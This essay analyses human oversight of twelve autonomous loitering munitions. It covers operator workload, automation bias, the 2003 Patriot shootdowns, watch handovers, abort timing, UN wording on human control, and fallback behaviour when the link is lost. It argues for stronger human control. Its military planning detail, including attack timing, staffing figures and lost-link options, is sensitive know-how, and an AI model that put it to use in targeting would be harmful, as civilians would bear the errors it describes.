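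### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats the weapons as independent, but on the mission one event can affect several at once. When the refugees enter the square at 08:50, every munition near the road needs attention in the same minute, so the average wait over six hours is a poor guide to the wait at that moment.

It also assumes that somebody knows the neglect time. For a delivery robot, this is roughly how long it can run unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable. For a munition, it is how long the commander will accept that nobody checks what its sensors are detecting, which is partly a moral choice. In nine minutes without a check, for example, a lorry can drive well over half the width of the square.

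*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) splits neglect time into how long the robot can operate unaided and how long the person believes it can. In the study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could run, and the error grew as the gap between the two times widened. An operator who distrusts the munitions and returns to each after three minutes, for one minute at a time, can handle only 3/1 + 1 = 4 of them, even without any waiting. An operator who trusts them for too long can handle more, but may miss it when one goes wrong.

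A robot stuck against a wall can report that it is stuck, but a munition that has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle detects no fault, so the operator has to find the error by looking. The formula also cannot show whether an operator would have time to intervene during a dive, which lasts seconds rather than minutes. It gives only the minimum number of people needed to watch the search, and assumes they have no other work.

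### One commander and a hundred robots

Some field tests suggest much higher numbers. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" They studied a team in OFFSET, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, during the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. One person at a time used a virtual reality headset to command a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated. The swarm searched a mock town and dealt with hostile objects.

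The researchers collected data from two commanders over twelve shifts. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from measurements such as heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. It classified about 3% of the usable estimates (377 of 12,181) as overload. On the visitors' day, one of the busiest shifts, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and overload reached 16% of estimates in the first 35 minutes.

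The longest spell of overload lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, during a shift with high winds and a failing radio network, while the commander was trying to get simulated vehicles to respond. A staffing plan based on the number of vehicles would not have accounted for this. Similarly, one operator could be too busy with four munitions during an hour when the video link keeps dropping.

The study supports a narrower answer than "Yes!" Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model, although watching was much of the job. Other people changed batteries, acted as safety spotters and relayed messages. Most importantly, the robots recognised objects by printed tags, so nobody had to tell a tractor from a tank. The study also did not measure how many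 wrong attacks a commander would have caught.

One of the commanders had to pick vehicles by hand, because the automatic selection could not be trusted to keep real and simulated vehicles apart, and reported feeling "red lined". A wrong choice could have endangered the spotters. Supervising a hundred robots was manageable as long as the commander could leave most choices to the software, but with weapons those are the choices that most need supervision.

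*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which its developers tested at five urban training sites over four years. At Fort Campbell, they aimed to show that one operator could command more than 150 vehicles. That exercise also tested giving orders to a swarm, which is easier to scale up than checking the swarm's targets.

Reports from Ukraine describe smaller numbers. In September 2025 a Ukrainian unit told journalists that it usually attacked with three drones linked by swarming software and had used as many as eight. The crew was a planner, a drone operator and a navigator, or about one person per drone in the usual attack. These press accounts of combat include no comparison group or count of errors, but they suggest that a plan for three operators and twelve munitions is already ambitious.

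### Attention over a long watch

Most of the mission will be dull. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and reported when it made a double step. There were 12 in each half hour. People missed about 16% of them in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three.

The munitions' operators may have just one refugee column to notice in six hours, and people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Real operators have more at stake than laboratory volunteers, and their video is more interesting than a dial, but they also get tired. On both OFFSET shifts that Adams and colleagues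 describe with a single commander, the commander's self-rated fatigue rose from 18 to 67 out of 100 within two hours.

Three seats therefore require more than three people. With four people per shift, each could watch for 90 minutes and then rest for 30, with one person changing over every half hour. Covering six hours with two such shifts would take eight people. More frequent breaks would keep them fresher but require more handovers, and information can get lost in each one.

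Giving operators other work might keep them awake, but it can also distract them from supervising. One version of Cummings and Mitchell's software warned operators of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. The people using it became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Short, unannounced tests on the video feed seem safer, provided operators can always tell immediately afterwards that they were tests.

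### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Even an operator who is wide awake may accept a wrong classification because the computer made it. This is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automation more than its accuracy justifies. It leads people to act on wrong advice and to overlook problems the system did not flag.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received advice that they were told came from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate amount and 16% for those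 with the most.

These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure reliance more than bias. Still, they suggest that a short introductory course could do harm if it makes operators comfortable with the software without teaching them when it fails.

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer for themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%. Adjusted to count only trials in which the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

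Kahn and colleagues think military education and training may explain the difference, but the study's design cannot establish that. The civilians took part in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the civilians' 52%, although a difference remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores.

Cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice at almost the same rate, in about 45% of trials. This is weak evidence of distrust, because the number of trials suggests that the count includes people who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. Distrust can still be dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's system had recorded the aircraft climbing, but members of the crew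 reported that it was descending towards them.

The experiment could not test the most important error on a long watch, doing nothing because no alert came. An operator may look at a tractor marked as an armoured vehicle without treating the mark as advice they can accept or reject.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training, but in only 4.6% when they heard that it was still being tested. The matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The cadets' response is a reason to give operators the error rates of the software version they are using, in conditions like those of the mission. For example, telling them that the software classified one tractor in thirty as an armoured vehicle in trials over farmland is much more useful than telling them that it is reliable.

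Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Training should therefore include many convincing mistakes by the system, since operators may see too few on real missions to learn to recognize them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air defence system shows what happens when crews lack this practice. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote an account of its automation for CNAS (2017). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot's software classifies the objects on the radar and an operator orders each launch. In automatic mode, the system launches by itself unless an operator stops it.

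On 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified it as an anti-radar missile heading straight for the battery. The aircraft did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. The battery could reach its headquarters only through another unit, because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. Its crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both men on board. A British inquiry later concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

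A day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and hit it. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot operators saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile. According to later accounts, a commander ordered the launchers made ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired at once. The missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

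A person ordered the first launch, so human approval alone did not save the Tornado. In the second case, the system fired after an order to get ready because of the mode it was in.

The two aircraft made up 18% of Patriot's engagements in the war, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Most of the others were successful attacks on Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine missile engagements. If the software had mistaken one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Almost a third of all alarms would then have been false, a higher share than a crew trained to expect missiles would have guessed.

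The board called Patriot a substantial success against missiles, but found that equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that units lacked a shared picture of the airspace. It also criticised the way crews used the system. The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators had learned to trust the software, as MIT Technology Review reported. Relying on automation this way may suit a heavy missile attack, which leaves little time for thought, but not when many friendly aircraft are flying. The board wanted operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

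The identification problem was not new. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes the board, which found the problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had practised against generic threats, not the ones specific to Iraq, and had not learned to spot false alarms.

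The head of the Army's air and missile defence centre asked for a separate study of human performance, which Hawley led. Hawley found fault with both the automation and the training. Designers had automated one task after another without working out what that left for people to do. Crews had practised set drills, but they needed enough expertise to recognise when the software was wrong. Years later, Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

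### Who answered for the crews' competence

The Army changed Patriot's software, hardware and tactics after the war, and its air defence school set up an advanced course for experienced operators. Government Executive also reported that work on a system for tracking friendly forces had sped up. But when the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, evaluated new Patriot software with soldiers between May 2012 and January 2013, it found that training still did not prepare operators for complex engagements. The same problem had appeared in two earlier tests, and it was worse this time because many of the test unit's experienced operators had moved to other posts beforehand.

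Several organisations affected the crews' competence. The school taught individual soldiers, and battalions drilled and certified their crews. Program offices decided what the displays showed, and personnel managers decided how long people stayed in a post. Each could do its own job properly and still leave a battery with a crew that passed its drills but could not tell a Tornado from a missile. No one seems to have been responsible for checking whether a crew could overrule the machine when it was wrong, and for keeping that crew off duty if it could not.

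The twelve munitions need somebody with that duty. The employing commander is a poor choice to set the standard, because a commander who is short of people at 05:30 will be tempted to accept whoever is available. The fleet authority has the test results and could set a practical examination. In one part, the operator might watch an hour of recorded video in which the software makes a few mistakes, and have to catch a minimum number of them to pass. The commander would then be responsible for using only people who had passed, and for the team as a whole. American forward air controllers already work under a similar arrangement.

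A pass should lapse after a major software update, because the update may remove the mistakes an operator has learned to look for and introduce others. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, says that when a system goes on learning after it enters service, people need further training to keep an accurate idea of how it behaves and how far to trust it. Displays that explain the AI's choices may help, but Puscas warns that they also add complexity, which can weaken human control.

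Besides this general knowledge, operators need to know the particular mission, including where the clinic and the road are, what local farm vehicles look like from above, and which stops they may order without asking anyone. They also need to know what the screen leaves out. If a munition displays only the vehicle it has classified, an operator may have to widen the picture to see who is standing nearby.

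### Handing over the watch

Even a trained operator who takes over at 09:00 knows nothing about the previous three hours. The duty table requires the incoming operator to accept the duty, but this achieves little until the operator knows what has happened.

The fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea on 6 July 1988 began after a failed handover. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate, but nobody told the night shift. When another pump failed that evening, the night shift started the one without the valve. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. An operator who resumes a paused munition without knowing why it was paused makes the same kind of mistake.

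There seems to be little direct research on handovers between people supervising autonomous weapons. During OFFSET, an equipment failure once forced the second commander to take over a few minutes into a shift, but the researchers collected no data on it. The best evidence comes from hospitals. A 2014 study tested a standard handover method for junior doctors at nine children's hospitals in North America. The method included training, a written document, and a summary by the incoming doctor of what they had heard. Medical errors fell by 23%, and harm from preventable errors by 30%. The study compared the same hospitals before and after the change, so other improvements may have contributed. It also did not measure the summary's effect separately.

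For one of the three seats, covering munitions 5 to 8, a handover at 09:00 might look like this:

| The outgoing operator explains | Example | The incoming operator confirms |
|---|---|---|
| State of each munition | 5, 6 and 8 are searching; 7 is on hold | Each number and state, checked against the screen |
| Reason for each hold | Refugees on tractors, last seen under trees by the road at 08:57 | The reason, and that only the commander or the named deputy may lift the hold |
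| Changes to the limits | No attacks within 300 m of the road since 08:53 | The new boundary, pointed out on the map |
| Mistakes and near misses | At 08:31, munition 6 marked a tractor as an armoured vehicle | What the mistake looked like |
| Technical trouble | Munition 8 loses its picture behind the ridge | When the picture last dropped out |
| Unfinished business | The commander has not yet answered the report about the refugees | Who will call the commander, and when |

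The incoming operator should then say aloud "I have munitions 5 to 8", and the log should record the time. If the summary is wrong, the outgoing operator corrects it and stays on watch. A spoken handover takes longer than signing a form, but people can sign without understanding what they are taking over.

Operators should report the software's mistakes at handover, because they adjust their trust in it as they watch it work. Someone who has seen a munition mark a tractor as a target will look at its next choice more carefully. The next operator has not seen that mistake and, unless told about it, may trust the software as much as someone who has only read a good test report.

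If the commander renews the munitions' authority every half hour, a renewal falls due at 09:00, just as the people who know what is on the road are leaving. The handovers could instead start at 09:05 and go one seat at a time, so that at least eight munitions always have an operator who is not also briefing a colleague. It would also help if incoming operators sat beside the outgoing ones for a few minutes beforehand, so they could see things that are harder to explain.

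The commander could also have each group of four munitions hold its attacks during its own handover, to avoid an attack while two people are each relying on the other to watch the screen. If the handover takes three minutes, each munition loses less than 1% of its six hours. However, an armoured vehicle might escape in that time, and the commander may decide against the pause if friendly troops are under fire.

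## Stopping an attack in time

Even a rested and well-trained operator with an abort button may be unable to stop an attack. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide to stop the attack, get permission if the orders require it, and send the command. The munition then has to carry out the command. The operator can stop the attack only if all of this takes less time than remains before impact.

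### The time budget

Suppose one of the twelve munitions begins to dive at a tractor from 2 km away. At 50 m/s it will hit in 40 seconds. The operator needs 10 seconds to notice the dive, 10 to recognise the tractor and the people on it, and 5 to decide. The command takes another 2 seconds to reach the munition and take effect:

10 + 10 + 5 + 2 = 27 seconds.

That leaves 13 seconds to spare. But if the operator spends the first 20 seconds on another munition, the total is 47 seconds, 7 seconds after the tractor is hit.

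The margin is slightly shorter than 13 seconds, because the munition needs room to turn away. If it needs 200 m to miss the tractor, the command must take effect within 36 seconds, which cuts the margin to 9 seconds. The manufacturer can measure the last point at which the attack can be aborted, and operators need to know it.

The staffing figures give a rough idea of how often an operator would be too busy. With three operators, each is checking a munition about 39% of the time, and three-quarters of those checks are of a munition other than the one that dives. Assume that checks vary in length exponentially around an average of one minute, and that operators finish a check before they turn to a dive. The share of dives they reach too late is then

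0.39 × 3/4 × exp(−13/60) ≈ 0.24,

or about one in four. With two operators it is 38%, and with one it is 68%.

An alarm at the start of each dive would remove most of this delay, since an operator can interrupt a routine check immediately. The alarm would help less if two munitions dived together. An operator who noticed both within 10 seconds would then spend 15 seconds on each in turn, and the second command would take effect after 42 seconds, 2 seconds too late.

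### Asking a superior

If the battalion lets only the employing commander decide to abort, the operator has to call, describe what is on the screen and wait for an answer. The commander might take 5 seconds to answer the radio, 10 to listen and 5 to decide. The total is again 47 seconds, and a commander who is in a briefing may not answer at all. In a 40-second dive, requiring permission therefore means that nobody can stop the attack, even though it looks like closer control.

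The commander could instead give the operator more time. If the munitions had to report each target and circle for 30 seconds before diving, the operator would have 70 seconds, which is enough even with the call. But a tank driving at 20 km/h travels about 170 m in those 30 seconds and may reach cover.

If a missile approaches a ship at 300 m/s and the ship's gun can hit it only within 1.5 km, the gun has 5 seconds to hit it. The crew therefore has to control the gun beforehand, by deciding when to switch it to automatic and in which directions it may fire. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes direct control, such as an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, which rests on trust in the machine's performance. The crew has only indirect control during those 5 seconds.

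The consequences of hesitating also differ. When operators wait because they doubt a munition's target, the usual risk is that a vehicle escapes, whereas waiting on the ship may kill the crew. That danger is a good reason to accept automatic fire against missiles, but it does not apply to a weapon that searches a road for six hours.

More time does not guarantee a better decision. The crew of the USS *Vincennes* fired about seven minutes after the Iranian airliner took off. Puscas attributes the mistake partly to an overly complex display and partly to too much trust in the ship's combat system.

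### What the screen has to show

Puscas says an interface should let the operator monitor the weapon's status (observability), understand how it behaves (predictability) and influence it (directability). An abort button provides only directability.

Puscas also uses a standard model of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, understands what they mean, and projects what will happen next. For the operator at 08:50, this means seeing the tractors, realising that they belong to a column of refugees, and expecting the other munitions to select them too. A red square labelled "armoured vehicle" makes a tractor easy to see but makes it harder for the operator to realise that it belongs to refugees.

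In studies of reconnaissance drones, operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed it and leaving the flying to the software. Operators of the munitions would probably want the same. But a diving munition's camera shows less of the surroundings as it gets closer, so the best view of the people near the tractor may come from another munition circling above. The screen should show that view without the operator having to search for it.

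The American directive requires a "readily understandable" interface, which is not necessarily a simple one. Puscas reports that many specialists think simplifying a display merely hides a system's complexity from its users. But nobody can study an explanation of the software's reasoning during a 40-second dive. That detail is more useful during the search, when an operator has time to learn that munition 6 is having trouble with farm vehicles. Once a dive begins, the screen could show only the view of the target, a countdown to the latest abort point, the stop control, and confirmation that the munition has turned away.

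Good design can save an operator several seconds in noticing a problem, but less time in understanding it. One expert told Puscas that in command centres nothing happens for long periods, then something suddenly does, and that it is hard to make sense of the situation "no matter how good the interface is". A unit should therefore check the 10-second figure for understanding by testing operators late in a quiet watch, because a demonstration with an alert operator would give too low a figure.

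### Pause, redirect, abort or switch off

Operators may have several ways to intervene, and the right one depends mainly on whether the munition has started its dive.

| Command | What the munition does | When it helps | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Keeps circling but may not attack | The operator doubts a target before the dive | Uses fuel, and the target may leave |
| Redirect | Searches another part of the square | Refugees are using the road | The operator has to choose a new area |
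| Abort | Breaks off its dive and climbs | The munition is diving at the wrong target | It may select the same target again |
| Switch off | Ends its mission | The munition is malfunctioning | The unit loses the munition, which may fall on somebody |

Switching off a munition can be the worst command during a dive. If it loses power 650 m from a tractor, it keeps moving towards the tractor at 50 m/s. Switching it off protects people only if it first steers away or at least disarms its warhead.

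An abort should automatically pause the munition, so that it does not climb, search and dive at the same tractor again. Other munitions may make the same mistake, so operators also need one command that pauses all twelve. Pausing suits an emergency because it is quick and the commander can reverse it. These commands do not help if jamming keeps them from reaching the munition.

### Who may stop and who may resume

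Under the duty table, any operator may stop an attack, but only the employing commander or a named deputy may resume it. A commander might prefer to make both decisions, because operators see the video but may not know that the vehicle in it is about to fire on friendly troops. Operators may also stop attacks too readily if they expect to be blamed for a wrong attack but not for a missed one.

The number of false stops could look alarming even if operators are quite good at telling wrong dives from right ones. If ten missions involve 120 dives in total and, as before, one dive in twenty is at a civilian vehicle, 6 dives are wrong and 114 are right. Operators who stop 80% of the wrong dives and 10% of the right ones make about 5 useful stops and 11 false ones, so roughly 70% of all stops are false.

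After a false stop, the munition has to climb and find its target again. If that takes three minutes, a tank driving at 20 km/h will have travelled 1 km. If the munitions find half of these targets again, the 11 false stops let five or six armoured vehicles escape. An enemy who notices the pattern could also drive tractors among the tanks to provoke more stops.

These drawbacks are serious, but requiring permission to stop an attack is a poor way to reduce them. In a 40-second dive, the 20-second call would prevent the 5 useful stops along with the 11 false ones. A better approach is to make resuming an attack faster. A deputy sitting beside the operators could hear the reason for a stop, look at the picture and let the attack resume within seconds, while the munition still has the vehicle in view. Commanders who expect heavy fighting have the most reason to assign a deputy to this role.

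Better training might also reduce false stops caused by too little trust in the software. There seem to be no published figures on how often operators of autonomous weapons stop correct attacks, so a unit would have to count false stops in its own exercises.

A pause should not end automatically after a few minutes, just as the munitions' authority should not renew automatically when nobody objects. A reminder to the commander would keep forgotten pauses from wasting fuel.

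### From "sufficient time" to "at all times"

The duty to suspend an attack has no fixed time limit, and proposals for new rules vary widely. Eklund compares several in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The ICRC asks for a communication link that lets people adjust or cancel the attack, and "sufficient time" to choose among options the system proposes, take back control or deactivate the weapon before it fires. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (iPRAW), an independent group of experts, asks that an operator be able to override the system "at any point in time". It adds that operators and commanders need the authority to intervene. A rule that let only an absent commander abort an attack would deny them that authority.

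Other proposals call for direct control and supervision "at all times". In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, the law lecturer Elliot Winter prefers this stricter approach because AI systems can reproduce the gender and racial biases in their training data. Constant supervision may not correct these biases, since an operator may share them or have too little time to question them.

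The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), is weaker. Under it, states should ensure that autonomous weapons can be deactivated "in a timely manner" and/or contain a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. Because of the "and/or", a munition that accepts no commands for six hours and then destroys itself could satisfy this measure. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president have jointly called for "timely intervention" as well as deactivation.

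The human role remained contentious until the end of the group's work. On 3 September 2026, the chair sent the paragraphs on it to an informal evening session, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Switzerland called the revised text a minimum basis for moving forward. The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, according to a later United Nations transcript. Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that references to control and judgement should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase, as the United Nations transcript of that session shows.

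A standard is of little use to a fleet authority or an inspector unless somebody can test whether a weapon and its crew meet it.

| Wording | What a test could measure | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient time" | Share of wrong dives that operators stop | Somebody has to set the pass mark and the workload |
| "In a timely manner" | Delay between command and deactivation | May ignore the time people need to notice and decide |
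| "At any point in time" | Latest moment at which an abort still works | No munition can comply right up to impact |
| "At all times" | Gaps in the watch or the link | An operator can watch constantly and still be too late |

"At all times" is the easiest standard to check, because logs record when the link was down or a seat was empty, but it only measures whether an operator was present and connected. "Sufficient time" is vaguer, but it becomes the most useful standard once somebody specifies the task, the crew and the success rate. Testers could insert simulated dives at wrong targets, unannounced, into a full watch with the normal number of munitions per operator. If the pass mark were 95%, a crew that stopped 59 out of 59 would meet it with 95% confidence (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). If the crew missed one, the test would need 93 dives to give the same confidence.

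A rule could require both a continuous watch and a tested success rate, with an exception for defences against missiles. It would probably be hard to get through the UN talks, but a defence ministry could adopt it without waiting for them.

### A symbol or the last safeguard

Some critics doubt that human oversight adds much, however the rule is worded. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that the dangers of AI-enabled weapons remain even with a human in the loop. Keating suggests that people who find human oversight comforting are thinking of someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. Petrov had minutes to think, and the warning was odd because it showed only a handful of missiles. An operator with a diving munition has 40 seconds and may see nothing unusual.

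Speed was also a concern at a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covered both autonomous targeting and software that advises human decision-makers. Witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). If so, the problem is even greater when an attack needs no approval and goes ahead unless somebody objects.

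According to Firlej and Taeihagh, American diplomats told the UN expert group that an operator who reflexively approves recommended strikes exercises little, if any, judgement. The same is true of an operator who reflexively lets every dive continue.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a mistaken attack in Afghanistan in August 2009. Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon that was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos authorised the attack, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos still thinks it would be a mistake to let machines decide in close combat on the ground, because they calculate probabilities but cannot judge intent or context. Autonomous weapons may work in emptier settings, such as the open ocean or high altitude.

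The story supports the critics more than Ramos allows. A trained officer with good communications and several sources of information made the wrong decision because the sources agreed with one another. An operator who sees only what the munition's own sensors show is even less likely to find a reason for doubt. Because a person made the decision, someone could answer for it, and Ramos took responsibility at once. This accountability matters afterwards, but it would not have protected the two Rangers.

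Removing the operator has its own dangers. *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026, Russian drones that their operators could no longer control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The drones' developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded beside civilians running for shelter, killing all three. Moffett calls the attack the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians.

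An operator who saw people near the petrol station might have called off the attack, though it is unclear whether an operator on that mission would have wanted to. The final error would have been much harder to correct, because a drone that swerves off course just before impact leaves no time for a 27-second sequence. A ban on attacking fuel canisters in a city would have protected the victims better than an abort button.

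Override is therefore a safeguard against errors that are visible early, such as a tractor in plain view at the start of a 40-second dive. It gives almost no protection against a late swerve, two simultaneous dives or a mistake that the video does not reveal. A force can find out which of these cases are common by logging when the operator first looked at each dive and how many seconds then remained.

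Ramos suggests that a system that compared the different sources and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome in 2009. On the munitions, a second program could compare each chosen target with the view from another munition and pause the attack when the two disagreed. Software can do this in a fraction of a second, which would leave the operator most of the 40 seconds, or more if the check came before the dive. Under the same rule that applies to people, the program could stop an attack, but only the commander could resume it.

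## Planning for lost contact

An abort command works only if it reaches the munition. Hills, jamming or a broken antenna can cut the link, and the operator then loses the munition's video, the ability to send it commands, or both.

Suppose the employing commander renews the munitions' authority at 08:00 for another 30 minutes, and the link to all twelve fails at 08:20, ten minutes before the authority expires. At 0.2 civilian vehicles an hour, the chance that at least one has entered the square since the renewal is about 6% when the link fails and 10% when the authority expires. By noon it would be 55%. The refugees on tractors arrive at 08:50, when no operator can see them.

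The authority to attack expires at 08:30, but it is harder to judge whether the munitions should keep it for the ten minutes after the link drops at 08:20. The commander renewed the authority because the square had been checked recently and operators could abort a dive. At 08:20 the check is still fairly recent, but operators can no longer abort a dive, which is a good reason to end the authority when the link drops. However, if the munitions stop attacking whenever they lose the link, the enemy can protect its tanks with a jammer, and the chance that a civilian vehicle enters the square during those ten minutes is only about 3%. A commander could reasonably choose either rule, but has to choose before launch. Otherwise the munitions will follow their default setting, which the commander may not know.

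The order also has to define lost contact. Munition 8's video cuts out whenever the munition passes behind the ridge, and it should not fly home each time. A cautious order might pause attacks at once and start the return only after two minutes without contact. If operators lose the video but can still send commands, they should pause the munition themselves, because it may not detect that its video has stopped arriving.

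### Who remains responsible

The commander remains responsible after the link breaks. Cherry and Johnson hold that the commander's duties to take constant care and to suspend disproportionate attacks last throughout the mission. But no one can be legally required to do the impossible, and at 08:21 the commander cannot suspend an attack. The most important decisions are therefore made before launch. Jamming is common in modern war, so a commander who made no plan for it would struggle to argue that it was unforeseeable.

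Commanders and operators still have duties after the link is lost. The commander can keep friendly troops out of the square, send a reconnaissance drone to look at the road, and have somebody warn the clinic. An inquiry could examine each of these steps. Operators remain responsible for reporting the lost link promptly.

Devitt, who designed advance control directives for periods like this, quotes a test from Liivoja and colleagues: a device far from its user remains under command if a specific person directs its activities and is accountable for its behaviour. The munitions might pass this test at 08:25, since they are following recent instructions. By 11:00 the commander would still be accountable, but it would be harder to argue that the commander was directing the munitions, because nobody would have been able to change their settings for almost three hours.

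### Air defence units on their own

Armed forces already have rules for units that lose contact with their headquarters. The American air defence manual, *FM 3-01*, describes three modes of control. Under centralised control, a higher headquarters must authorise each engagement, while under decentralised control it monitors the unit and steps in only when necessary. The third mode, "autonomous operations", begins when a firing unit has lost all communications with higher headquarters, including voice, data and chat.

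The unit's commander then takes full responsibility for its weapons, both for firing and for failing to fire. The unit may engage hostile targets under the existing rules of engagement, its last weapons control status and any earlier directives. The manual also advises commanders to plan primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication, and to make sure the backups do not depend on the primary one.

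The manual's general rule does not narrow a unit's permissions when the unit loses contact. A unit at weapons free, the loosest status, can stay there even though the airspace may have changed since its last orders. A commander could instead order the unit to move to a stricter status when communications fail, from weapons free to weapons tight, or from weapons tight to weapons hold. The unit would let more attackers through but keep its right to defend itself.

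The shooting down of the British Tornado by a Patriot crew in 2003 shows why a fallback might help. The UK Ministry of Defence described the crew as operating autonomously, although it still had an indirect radio link. The crew had no access to the wider air picture, which the British board thought would probably have helped it identify the jet as friendly. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the picture would have shown that the Tornado was one of a pair and that the other aircraft's identification equipment was working.

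*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation found that the crew that killed two allies had fired in perceived self-defence and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. A stricter control status alone would not have prevented the deaths, because even weapons hold allows self-defence. The rules for deciding what counts as an attack would also have had to be stricter.

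When a munition loses contact, its permissions should narrow further than a battery's would, because it has nobody on board to take over responsibility. A battery still has an officer who can look at the radar, doubt the computer and wait.

### What the munition does next

Designers can give a weapon several behaviours for lost contact, and the commander may be able to choose among them.

| Behaviour | Military value | Risk to civilians | Risk to friendly forces |
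|---|---|---|---|
| Return | Saves the munition for another mission | Low, unless it crashes on the way | It arrives armed and may look like an enemy drone |
| Hold fire and circle | Keeps the munition ready in case the link recovers | Low until the fuel runs out | Low, but it takes up airspace |
| Disable itself | Makes it less useful to the enemy | It may fall on somebody or leave live explosive behind | The same, if it is above friendly troops |
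| Finish the attack already approved | Defeats jamming near the target | Nobody can stop a mistaken attack | The same, if the vehicle is friendly |
| Go on searching | Highest, because jamming achieves little | Grows with every hour | Troops who enter the square may become targets |

An order can combine these responses to lost contact. For example, the twelve munitions might hold fire and circle until 08:30, then return, and disable themselves over empty ground if they cannot reach the landing site. Some loitering munitions cannot land, so circling only delays the decision about where they should come down.

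Disabling an aircraft in flight has its own dangers. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that an American MQ-1B Predator lost all communications after an electrical failure during the Iraq war. It began a flight termination routine, shut down its engine, went into a spin and crashed north-east of the base at Balad. A weapon that shuts down its engine above a village may be more dangerous than one that keeps flying with its warhead disarmed.

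Permission to finish an approved attack after contact is lost can be narrow or broad, depending on what the person approved. If an operator picked out a tank and the link failed three seconds before impact, the human judgement is only seconds old. On the twelve-munition mission, the munitions pick the vehicles, and an operator who has not yet aborted a dive may not have looked at it.

In the earlier example, if operators with a working link stop 80% of the wrong dives and 10% of the right ones, about 1% of completed attacks are wrong. Without a link, every dive goes ahead and 5% are wrong. The commander could limit these errors by letting a munition finish a dive only if an operator had confirmed its target before the link failed.

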